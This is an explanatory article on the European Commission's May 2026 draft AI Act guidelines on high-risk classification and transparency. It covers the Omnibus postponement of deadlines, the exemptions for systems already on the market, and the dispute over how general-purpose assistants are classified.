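# The European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI classification and transparency

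## What the two drafts are and the law they interpret

In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published two sets of draft guidelines on the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The first, published on 8 May, is the "transparency draft". It covers Article 50, which requires businesses and public bodies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at certain kinds of AI-generated content. The second, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), followed on 19 May and is the "classification draft". It covers Article 6, which sets out which AI systems count as "high-risk" and therefore face the strictest requirements short of a ban.

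Anyone who builds or uses AI in Europe must initially answer the questions behind both drafts themselves, because no public office classifies AI systems in advance. The company that puts a system on the market assesses it, and national authorities check the assessment afterwards. If a maker of recruitment software wrongly decides that its product is not high-risk, it will skip the risk management, technical documentation and human oversight that the Act requires, and may be fined. A company that wrongly classifies its product as high-risk will pay for unnecessary compliance work.

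The Commission published the drafts within two weeks of the 7 May political deal to amend the Act. That deal became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (the Omnibus), which postponed the high-risk rules but kept the original date of 2 August 2026 for most of the transparency duties. The classification draft therefore explains rules that do not yet apply, while most of the duties in the transparency draft were due to apply less than three months after its publication.

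### The AI Act in outline

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The Council and the Parliament then made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose AI models such as the large language models behind chat assistants, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August that year. It has 113 articles in thirteen chapters. The rules for AI systems are in chapters two (prohibited practices), three (high-risk systems) and four (transparency).

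These rules depend on the risk that a use of AI poses, which the European Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, divides into four levels. The highest level covers nine practices that are illegal. Eight have been illegal since February 2025, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Omnibus added the ninth, which took effect in December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

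High-risk systems are one level down. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates the creditworthiness of loan applicants, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Such systems are legal, but their makers and users must meet many requirements in Chapter III of the Act. The third level consists of systems that pose a transparency risk, mainly that people may not realise they are talking to a machine or looking at something a machine made. All other systems pose minimal or no risk, and these rules don't apply to them.

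A single system can sit on two of the four levels at once, so the Commission's drawing of them as a pyramid is a little misleading. Emotion recognition, for example, is banned in workplaces and schools. Elsewhere, the Commission lists it as an example of a high-risk use, and whoever uses it must also inform the people exposed to it, which is a transparency duty under Article 50. The class therefore depends on what someone does with the technology and where, and a company that has settled the high-risk question must still check the transparency duties separately.

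General-purpose AI models fall outside the AI Act's risk tiers and have their own chapter, which regulates them by capability. A company that trains a large language model and also sells a chat assistant built on it has to check both sets of rules, one for the model and one for the assistant.

### Providers and deployers

A company's obligations depend on its role as well as on the class of the system. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem is not a deployer. If a software company sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain that runs job applications through it, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A bank that builds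 a credit-scoring system and uses it in-house is both a provider and a deployer.

In the classification draft, the European Commission reminds deployers, importers and distributors that they may take on a provider's obligations under Article 25(1) in three situations. They may do so if they put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modify such a system and it remains high-risk, or change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third is probably the easiest to do by accident, for example when an employer uses a general chat assistant to rank job applicants. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will cover these cases in more detail.

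### The two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 has two routes into the high-risk class, and a system needs to meet only one of them.

The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI in goods, such as machinery, toys and medical devices, that already fall under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. A system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product must also undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it against the legal requirements before sale. A safety component is a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

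The listed-use route, in Article 6(2), has nothing to do with product law. Annex III lists particular uses of AI in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the administration of justice

A system intended for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk unless it qualifies for an exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk. Operating in one of the annex's eight areas is not enough to make a system high-risk, since much of the software in schools and personnel departments does things the annex does not mention.

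### The four duties of Article 50

The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) lists two duties for providers and two for deployers. Providers must inform people that they are interacting with an AI system. They must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated or manipulated content, which software can detect even when people can't see or hear them.

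Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by their bodily features). They must also disclose deep fakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, recordings or videos that would falsely appear authentic, and AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest. A newspaper that illustrates a story with a synthetic photograph of a minister must therefore disclose it, even if the maker of the image generator has already marked the file.

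### The drafts as documents

The classification draft is by far the longer of the two, at 167 pages by the law firm Hogan Lovells's count. The Commission issued it in three parts so that readers interested in one product or use need not read the rest. The part on general principles is only five pages long and covers the definition of an AI system, the role of the provider's intended purpose, the dates of application and the procedure for later review. Its paragraph numbers jump from 14 to 448 because the paragraphs in between are in the other two parts, one on Annex I and one on Annex III. By that numbering, about 430 of the draft's 451 paragraphs deal with particular products and uses.

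That proportion reflects the legal basis, Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to supply practical examples of systems that are high-risk and of systems that are not. The draft is largely a catalogue of such examples, with reasons for each. The Commission cautions that the examples are not exhaustive and may change over time. It adds that a system's inclusion does not make its use lawful, since other legislation still applies. For example, a company could classify a listed hiring tool correctly and still break data protection law by using it.

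The draft also covers only classification. The Commission has promised further guidelines on how providers of high-risk systems are to meet the resulting requirements, but has not given a date.

The transparency draft rests on a different provision, Article 96(1)(d), which requires the Commission to issue guidelines on putting Article 50 into practice. The Commission wrote the draft while independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), the guidelines clarify the scope of the legal duties and cover matters outside the code. The code is for companies that want a recognised way to show that they comply.

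### What Commission guidelines can do in law

The European Commission says that the classification draft is not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The same applies to the transparency guidelines.

If a national authority cites an example in the guidelines when telling a company to treat its product as high-risk, the company can challenge that decision before a national court. If the meaning of Article 6 is in doubt, the court can refer the question to the Court of Justice, which will start from the text of the Act and is free to reject the Commission's reading. Such cases are slow, and the high-risk rules do not apply yet, so the guidelines are likely to be the most authoritative reading available for some years.

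They also matter because they may influence how authorities enforce the law. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on the market and can order corrections. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls the classification draft a strong indication of how the Commission will approach the question, and adds that national authorities are expected to follow it too. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, expects those authorities to use the final transparency guidelines as their primary reference. These are lawyers' forecasts and don't establish a legal duty to follow the Commission. They are plausible, though, because an authority with a small staff and a new law to enforce has little reason to develop a rival interpretation from scratch. For general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems, the supervisor is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, so the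 same institution writes the guidelines and enforces the law.

If a system closely matches a "not high-risk" example, its provider will have a good defence if an authority questions the classification, though a somewhat weaker one in court. Providers who think the Commission has misread the Act can act on their own reading, but they should expect to have to defend it.

If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written by the European standards bodies at the Commission's request, the Act presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirements. Guidelines create no such presumption. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

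The Commission can also change some of the law itself by delegated act, a binding measure it adopts under powers given by the legislators. Under certain conditions, it may add, amend or remove uses in Annex III, or alter the conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption. The Act provides for a yearly review of the Annex III list. The list could therefore change after a company has correctly classified its system, even if the guidelines and the system stay the same.

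### How the transparency guidelines became final

The consultation on the transparency draft ran for less than four weeks, from 8 May to 3 June 2026, and closed about two months before the transparency duties began to apply.

EU guidelines must exist in all the official languages before formal adoption, and there was no time to translate them before 2 August. So on 20 July the Commission approved the content of a revised English text (the July text, from here on) and postponed formal adoption. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), numbered C(2026) 5054, states that the guidelines will become applicable only on formal adoption, once all language versions are available.

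This has caused some confusion about what was final and when. Faegre Drinker already called the July text the final version on 30 July, which was reasonable as to content because that text had replaced the May draft. Formally, though, no guidelines were applicable when the Article 50 duties took effect on 2 August. The gap probably mattered little for compliance, because the duties come from the Act and the Commission had already published its reading of them.

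The European Commission has since formally adopted the transparency guidelines, presumably on 5 November or just before. Its page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, refers to them as adopted and offers the text in 23 languages. InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), a notice from the European documentation centre at the University of Valencia, reports that they appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November as C/2026/6005. The Official Journal text is now the version to quote.

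### Where the classification draft stands

The other set of guidelines, on high-risk classification, is late. The Commission held a first consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, and Article 6(5) required it to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026. It published only a draft, more than three months after that deadline. A spokesperson said the timetable was revised to take in as much feedback as possible, according to Duball's article *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

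More than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules, largely because the guidance and standards they needed were still missing as the deadline approached. According to Duball, the Commission's delay was a key reason the Omnibus went through so quickly. Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general at the Commission, had told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that the amendment would allow "a bit more time" for guidelines, specifications or standards.

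The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, after a one-month extension. Duball, Hogan Lovells and Digital Policy Alert give the original date of 23 June. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, on the official AI Act Service Desk, gives the later date, as does Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm notice dated 18 June. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded attributes the extension to requests from stakeholders.

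No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. The same newsletter gives the end of 2026 as the target for adoption, but that date may be unreliable because the newsletter is a secondary source and gets at least one point about the draft wrong. It claims that the Commission does not address the postponed deadlines there, but paragraph 448 gives the new dates. The first high-risk rules are due to apply in December 2027, so the Commission could miss the target by several months and still leave companies some time to prepare. Until it adopts a final text, companies have to classify their systems using a draft whose examples may change.

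## Working out which dates apply to a system

A company's current duties depend on how the Act classifies its system and when the first copy reached the EU market. The Omnibus changed several dates less than a week before the old ones took effect, so much earlier guidance is out of date, including a paragraph of the Commission's draft classification guidelines.

### From a conditional delay to fixed dates

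When the Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, the high-risk rules for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but companies still lacked the technical standards meant to help them comply. The Commission wanted to make the start date depend on those standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the Commission would first confirm that standards or other compliance tools were available. The rules would then apply to listed uses six months later and to products twelve months later. If the confirmation came late or never, the rules would still apply to listed uses on 2 December 2027 and to products on 2 August 2028.

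Business groups disagreed about whether the dates should be fixed. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted them to depend on standards and official guidance. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and communications companies, preferred fixed deadlines and suggested the Commission's two latest dates.

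The legislators chose fixed dates too. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament settled its own later that month, with the aim of "predictability and legal certainty", according to *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026), a notice from SCL, a society of technology lawyers. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account by the law firm Cuatrecasas of where each amendment came from, confirms that both institutions rejected the conditional mechanism. They fixed the start dates at the latest ones in the Commission's proposal, so the rules can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early.

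Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). A footnote in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the same dates for both votes. The European Parliamentary Research Service instead dates the adoption to 29 May, probably a slip for 29 June, since its own legislative summary (2026) has Parliament approving the deal on 16 June.

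The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun.

The Commission published the classification draft on 19 May, when the postponement was still only a political agreement. Paragraph 448 gives the original dates and adds that they "are now postponed with the AI Omnibus". *Artificial intelligence*, an update from the law firm Osborne Clarke, included the missing condition that the Omnibus had to enter into force before 2 August 2026. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a note from the law firm William Fry, treated the draft as confirmation that the dates had already moved. If the vote had slipped past the summer break, companies that relied on paragraph 448 would have been in breach of rules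 they thought were sixteen months away.

The legislators adopted the agreed dates, so paragraph 448 is now correct. But paragraph 449, on systems already on the market, is incorrect because it still uses a cut-off of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus has replaced.

### The dates before and after the Omnibus

| Rule | Original date | Date now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses (Article 6(2), Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
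| High-risk rules for products (Article 6(1), Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| Transparency duties in general (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Marking by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 (Article 50(2)) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months later |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | None |
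| Ban on AI systems for sexual images without consent and for child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 | New |

The high-risk delay covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the obligations of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. Article 6 is in Section 1, so companies have no legal duty to classify their systems yet. A company designing a recruitment product now should still classify it, because the classification determines what the company has to build. The legislators excluded only Article 6(5), the legal basis for the classification guidelines, from the delay.

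The Omnibus removed machinery from the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the Omnibus requires these to apply by the same date, 2 August 2028.

For Article 50, the extra time covers only the providers' duty to add machine-readable marks, and only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* is too broad in describing Article 50(2) as postponed to 2 December, because an image generator launched on 3 August 2026 had to mark its output from the first day.

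According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed six months for this transition and the Council agreed, while Parliament wanted three. They settled on four in the final negotiations.

Several other parts of the Act already apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first bans and the duty to promote AI literacy among staff took effect on 2 February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose AI models followed on 2 August 2025. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement of all these rules and of the transparency duties began on 2 August 2026.

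### Systems that are already on the market

Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the EU market or in service before the date the high-risk rules start to apply, its provider and deployers have no high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities.

The Omnibus changed the cut-off, which had been 2 August 2026 for every system, even though the product rules were due to start a year later. A medical device launched in early 2027 would have been too late for protection, although no high-risk rules applied to it at launch. The new cut-off is the date on which Chapter III applies under Article 113. That article now sets two dates for high-risk systems, so the cut-off is most naturally read as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

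Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, only the first unit of a "type and model" has to be on the market by then, because its date applies to all the others. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one AI-equipped scanner in June 2028 can go on selling identical scanners in 2029 or 2035 without any high-risk duties or new certificate. The rule is harder to apply to software, since an online service has no units in the ordinary sense. A customer who signs up in 2029 for an unchanged version presumably gets another unit of the same model, but the recital doesn't address this case.

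A significant change to the design after the cut-off ends the protection, and the provider must then meet all the high-risk requirements, including the conformity assessment. Article 111(2) refers only to significant changes, so a minor update doesn't end the protection. The recital is stricter, saying that further units are safe "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", but a recital can't override an article.

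How large a change has to be is less clear. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An older system may never have had such an assessment, so there may be no plan to compare the change with. Replacing the model that ranks job applicants would probably count as significant, and correcting a spelling mistake on the results page would not.

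Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The deadline depends on whom the system is for, so it also covers a private company's product for town councils. AI components of the EU's own large-scale databases, such as the Schengen Information System used at borders, must comply by 31 December 2030 if they were in place before 2 August 2027.

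### Four systems and their dates

Suppose a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants was first sold in March 2026. Since 2 August 2026, its provider has had to make sure that applicants know they are talking to an AI system, because that duty has no transition period. Annex III lists ranking applicants as a high-risk use, so the high-risk rules would normally apply from 2 December 2027. But because the chatbot was on the market before then, Article 111(2) exempts the provider and the private employers who use it from those rules, unless the provider significantly changes its design after that date. A competitor that launches a similar product in January 2028 must comply with the high-risk rules from its first sale.

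Few software companies leave a product unchanged for years, so the protection may not last long. The provider would also be unwise to remove the notice telling applicants about the AI, even though Article 111(2), read literally, exempts an older high-risk system from everything in the Act except the bans, and so from the duty to give that notice. Recital 39 presents the rule as a grace period from the high-risk requirements, and under the literal reading people would be entitled to less information about a chatbot because it was high-risk.

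The provider of an image generator launched in 2025 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the generator's output. That transition period, which is now over, applied only to providers, so a newspaper that used the generator to make a deep fake in September 2026 already had to disclose it.

The same provider faced a second change on 2 December, when the ban on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a newsletter on AI law, notes that both changes can lead to fines. The ban has no exception for older systems. It can cover a general image generator whose maker never intended such images, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards against them are inadequate.

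A medical device that uses AI to find tumours in scans falls under the product route if device law requires a third-party conformity assessment. The high-risk rules then apply to it from 2 August 2028. The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the manufacturer should learn about a year ahead how much of the Act will apply in full. Device law continues to apply throughout.

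A manufacturer that plans to use its usual certifier should also ask whether that certifier has applied for designation under the AI Act. Under recital 18 of the Omnibus, bodies that already certify products under sector laws may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI without a separate designation for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the product rules begin.

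Some devices fall under both routes. Software that decides which emergency patients to treat first can be a medical device and also appears in Annex III. The Omnibus requires providers of such software to follow the assessment procedure in product law, but it sets no special date. Article 113 applies the earlier date to any system classified under Annex III, so the safe assumption is that the rules apply from 2 December 2027.

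The last case is a tool that a welfare office has used since 2024 to decide who qualifies for benefits. This is a listed use, but the tool was in service before the cut-off, so the office and its supplier have no high-risk duties until 2 August 2030, unless the supplier significantly redesigns the tool after 2 December 2027. Article 50 probably adds no duties in the meantime, since the tool doesn't talk to claimants or generate content for them.

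The Omnibus kept the 2030 deadline but applied it to more systems. Under the old text, a welfare tool introduced in early 2027 would have had to comply immediately. Now it has until 2030, so people who claim benefits may not get the Act's high-risk protections until six years after the Act entered into force.

### One harmonised standard so far

The lack of standards was the main reason for the delay. Only one harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, was available by October 2026. It covers quality management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to control how it designs, tests and maintains its products. The standard applies to AI providers in any sector, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible for it.

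A harmonised standard takes legal effect, creating a presumption of compliance with the Act, only when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, not when the standards bodies publish it. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each standard first and publishes the reference if satisfied. Digital Policy Alert dates the standards bodies' adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, about three months later. Each of the remaining standards will have to go through the same process before December 2027.

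European Parliament Research lists the other standards as still in development. A provider can therefore use a recognised standard to show that its organisation is well run, but none is yet dedicated to matters such as training data quality, accuracy or logging. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that complies without them has to work out for itself what the law requires and persuade an authority that it got it right, which is harder for a small company than for one with a legal department.

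Some of the Commission's promised guidance will also arrive late. Guidelines for makers of AI-equipped products are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the product rules start. Guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers of listed uses only three months to act on it. The rules' start dates are now fixed, so a lack of standards or guidance will not postpone them again unless legislators pass another amendment.

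### The argument over the delay

In recital 40 of the Omnibus, the legislators justify the delay by citing late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The evidence supports both reasons. Four months after the original date for listed uses, most of the standards still don't exist. Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025, but by the summer of 2026 only a few had told the Commission who to contact. The Future of Privacy Forum lists Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, along with Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, whose choices still needed final national approval.

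If the high-risk rules had started on time, companies in many countries would have faced legal duties with little technical help and, in some places, no working authority to ask. The law firm William Fry therefore calls the justification for the delay "defensible on its own terms", but considers the delay useful only if the Commission uses the time to build what enforcement needs. It also warns companies against waiting, since risk management, documentation and human oversight take months to design and test.

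The savings are a weaker argument. Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but the Commission made that estimate for its original, conditional proposal. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. A sixteen-month delay in protections for job applicants and people seeking credit seems more than technical. The small firms that answered the Commission's call for evidence had mostly asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance, not for changes to the law.

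Consumer and civil society groups, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, objected that the delay would leave people unprotected for longer. NGOs and citizens who responded to the Commission disputed the need for it. People still have some protection in the meantime, because data protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to a hiring system, as do the Act's own bans and transparency duties. But these laws mostly help after something has gone wrong, or require only that people be told AI is involved. The high-risk rules would make a provider test for bias, keep records and provide for human oversight before the system rejects anyone.

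The sixteen-month delay also favours companies that launch early, because it postponed both the start of the rules and the cut-off for exempting older systems. A private-sector hiring tool that enters the market in November 2027 can avoid the high-risk requirements for as long as its design stays essentially the same, possibly permanently, while one that enters a month later must meet them all. The earlier tool's provider would also have a reason to avoid a significant redesign, even one that made the tool fairer, because it would end the exemption.

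There is a reasonable case for some protection of this kind, because rebuilding a product that was lawful at launch can be expensive. But the lack of standards doesn't justify protecting older systems indefinitely, since they can use the standards too once those exist. The legislators accepted a final deadline of 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, and they could have set one for private companies as well.

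## Describing the system and its intended purpose

A provider classifies its product based on a description of what the product is and what it is for. The "general principles" part of the classification draft covers that description in paragraphs 8 to 14. Industry criticism has focused mostly on paragraph 12, which deals with general-purpose AI systems such as chat assistants.

Suppose a software vendor sells a general chat assistant to all kinds of businesses, and a hotel group subscribes. The group's personnel department uploads job descriptions, writes standing instructions and connects the assistant to the mailbox where applications arrive. The assistant then scores each applicant out of ten and lists the top twenty. This use is high-risk because Annex III includes filtering job applications, and ranking people is too substantial a task for the Article 6(3) exemption. Whether the vendor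 or the hotel group is responsible as the provider depends mostly on what the vendor wrote about its product.

### The AI-system test

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Ordinary software that does not meet this definition is outside the Act, even when it makes decisions about people.

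Most of the definition excludes very little, since adaptation is optional and nearly all software runs with some autonomy and affects something. The main limit is the requirement that a system "infers" how to produce its outputs. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the hotel group's online form rejects everyone who ticks "no" beside "Do you have a work permit?", the form is not an AI system, because it only applies a rule that a person wrote. The chat assistant is an AI system because its underlying model learned from data how to produce answers such as a score of seven out of ten for a given CV, without anyone writing a rule that links the two.

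The European Commission confirms in paragraph 9 that not every automated decision-making system qualifies as an AI system, but it gives no examples and refers to its separate 2025 guidelines on the definition. The difficult cases are simple statistical models. A logistic regression, for instance, combines a few weighted facts about a borrower into a probability of repayment. The weights come from data, as in an AI system, but the technique is decades old and the formula can fit on one line. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, opposes suggestions to leave linear and logistic regression out of Annex III because such models can affect credit, insurance prices and welfare.

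That is a good policy argument, because a refused borrower is no better off if a simple formula made the decision. But it is incomplete as a reading of the Act. Article 3(1) concerns how a system produces its output, and the output's effect on people matters only later, at classification. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that banks still struggle with the more basic task of deciding which of their systems meet the definition and where one system ends and the next begins.

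### Whose words fix the purpose

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for this is what the provider has written or said in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and sales or promotional material. A customer's video about using the system to rank applicants therefore doesn't change its intended purpose, though it presumably would if the provider put the video on its own website as a success story.

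The provider has to decide the system's purpose before the product goes on sale. In paragraph 78, the European Commission adds that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, and the law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft the same way. This logic also protects vendors, because an authority that found a thousand hotels ranking applicants with the assistant would still have to show that the vendor's own materials covered that use. A promise that a human will review each ranking does not change the purpose.

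Where a use listed in Annex III involves evaluating individuals, providers should count it even if it is only one of several (paragraph 72). Classification also depends on who the product is for. The Commission places a tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs outside the hiring category, because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees its advice. So an assistant that isn't high-risk when an applicant uses it could be high-risk when the hotel group does.

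In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe the system's functions and contexts of use unambiguously. The law firm Gowling WLG calls intended purpose a critical and "often underdeveloped" concept. That seems plausible, since engineers usually write the technical documentation, lawyers write the terms, and marketing staff write the website. The Commission reads all of these together. It adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies, where vendors tend to put their restrictions, to the documents listed in Article 3(12).

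Under paragraph 12, a provider cannot exclude a use merely by asserting the exclusion if its "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes that use. For example, terms of service that prohibit use in hiring would not be enough if the vendor's website offered a ready-made template called "Rank your applicants". Any limit has to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials. The Commission's position is well supported, because the legislators themselves included promotional material in the definition of intended purpose. WSGR Data Advisor, the blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, accordingly advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system.

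### Assistants sold for any task

Many vendors sell a general-purpose AI system, one built on a general-purpose model and able to serve many purposes, and advertise it for almost any task without promoting or excluding hiring. Paragraph 12 also covers this case. If the provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem its intended purpose to include those uses, and the system will be high-risk. This applies "in particular" where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do, as ranking CVs with a chat assistant clearly is.

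DLA Piper describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and gives ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as examples of the multi-purpose tools its clients ask about. The firm thinks the presumption may be hard to rebut, since many vendors openly mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing. "Presumption" seems the right word, because a vendor that said nothing about high-risk uses would be treated as intending them. An assistant that people use mainly to write emails could therefore be high-risk for marking exams and scoring borrowers as well as for hiring, and its vendor would have to manage the risks of each.

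The day after the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups had warned the draft could bring general-purpose AI into the high-risk class. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, detailed this complaint in its July response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), which says that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. In a position paper from September 2026, which accuses the Commission of giving up the Act's risk-based approach, BSA argues that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use of a general tool, so the Commission has replaced a test of purpose with a test of capability.

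BSA overstates what paragraph 12 demands. It describes the draft as treating a system as high-risk unless the provider "consistently prevents" every high-risk use, but the Commission asks providers to limit or exclude those uses in their materials and does not mention blocking them technically. A vendor that doesn't know what its customers do with an assistant can still state these limits, because it controls its own website and contracts.

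The legal part of the objection is better. Article 3(12) refers to a use "specified" in the provider's information, and a vendor that never mentions hiring has not specified it in any ordinary sense. Article 25 also covers customers who turn a general-purpose system "which has not been classified as high-risk" into a high-risk one, so the legislators evidently expected many such systems to start outside the class. Even the Commission doesn't always treat capability as enough. In a footnote on hiring, it says software for comparing tenders is not high-risk just because it could, in theory, evaluate a bid from a self-employed person.

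The case for paragraph 12 is that BSA's alternative would be too easy to exploit. BSA proposes that an assistant should escape the high-risk class if the vendor presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Almost any vendor could truthfully say this and keep selling to recruitment departments. Protections for job applicants would then depend on whether the vendor had built a dedicated hiring product or a general one that does the same job, even though the effect on a rejected applicant is the same.

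The draft also appears to contradict itself. Paragraph 10 puts "reasonably foreseeable misuse" outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later foreseeability helps to bring a use inside it. The two paragraphs are consistent if a foreseeable use becomes misuse only when the vendor has excluded it. On that reading, the hotel group is misusing the assistant if the vendor has clearly ruled out hiring, but it is hard to see what the group is doing wrong if the vendor has said "use it for anything".

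On that reading, paragraph 12 is defensible for vendors that court business users in personnel, education or lending, but much harder to defend for a vendor that has said little. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses and to add examples of contractual limits that would be good enough. The second request is hard to argue with, because the general principles contain no such examples and a vendor that wants to comply currently has only the words "clearly, concretely, and coherently" to go on.

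If the final text keeps paragraph 12, few vendors are likely to choose to meet the high-risk requirements for an all-purpose assistant. It is much cheaper to exclude every listed use from every document, which also leaves the hotel group with the problem.

### When the customer becomes the provider

If the hotel group has changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one, Article 25(1)(c) makes the group the provider. It must then assess the system's conformity, write technical documentation and manage the risks of a model it did not train. DLA Piper says the user defines the intended purpose "in the regulatory sense", which is slightly imprecise. Under Article 3(12) only a provider's intention counts, so the user's intention matters only once Article 25 makes the user a provider.

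A purpose can change only if it was different before, so the vendor's materials decide the hotel group's role as well as the vendor's.

| The vendor's materials | The assistant as sold | The hotel group | What the vendor owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote ranking CVs, but prohibit it in the terms of service | High-risk | Deployer | A provider's full duties |
| Offer the assistant for any task, with no limits | High-risk under paragraph 12, not high-risk in BSA's view | Deployer under paragraph 12, provider in BSA's view | A provider's full duties under paragraph 12, help for the new provider in BSA's view |
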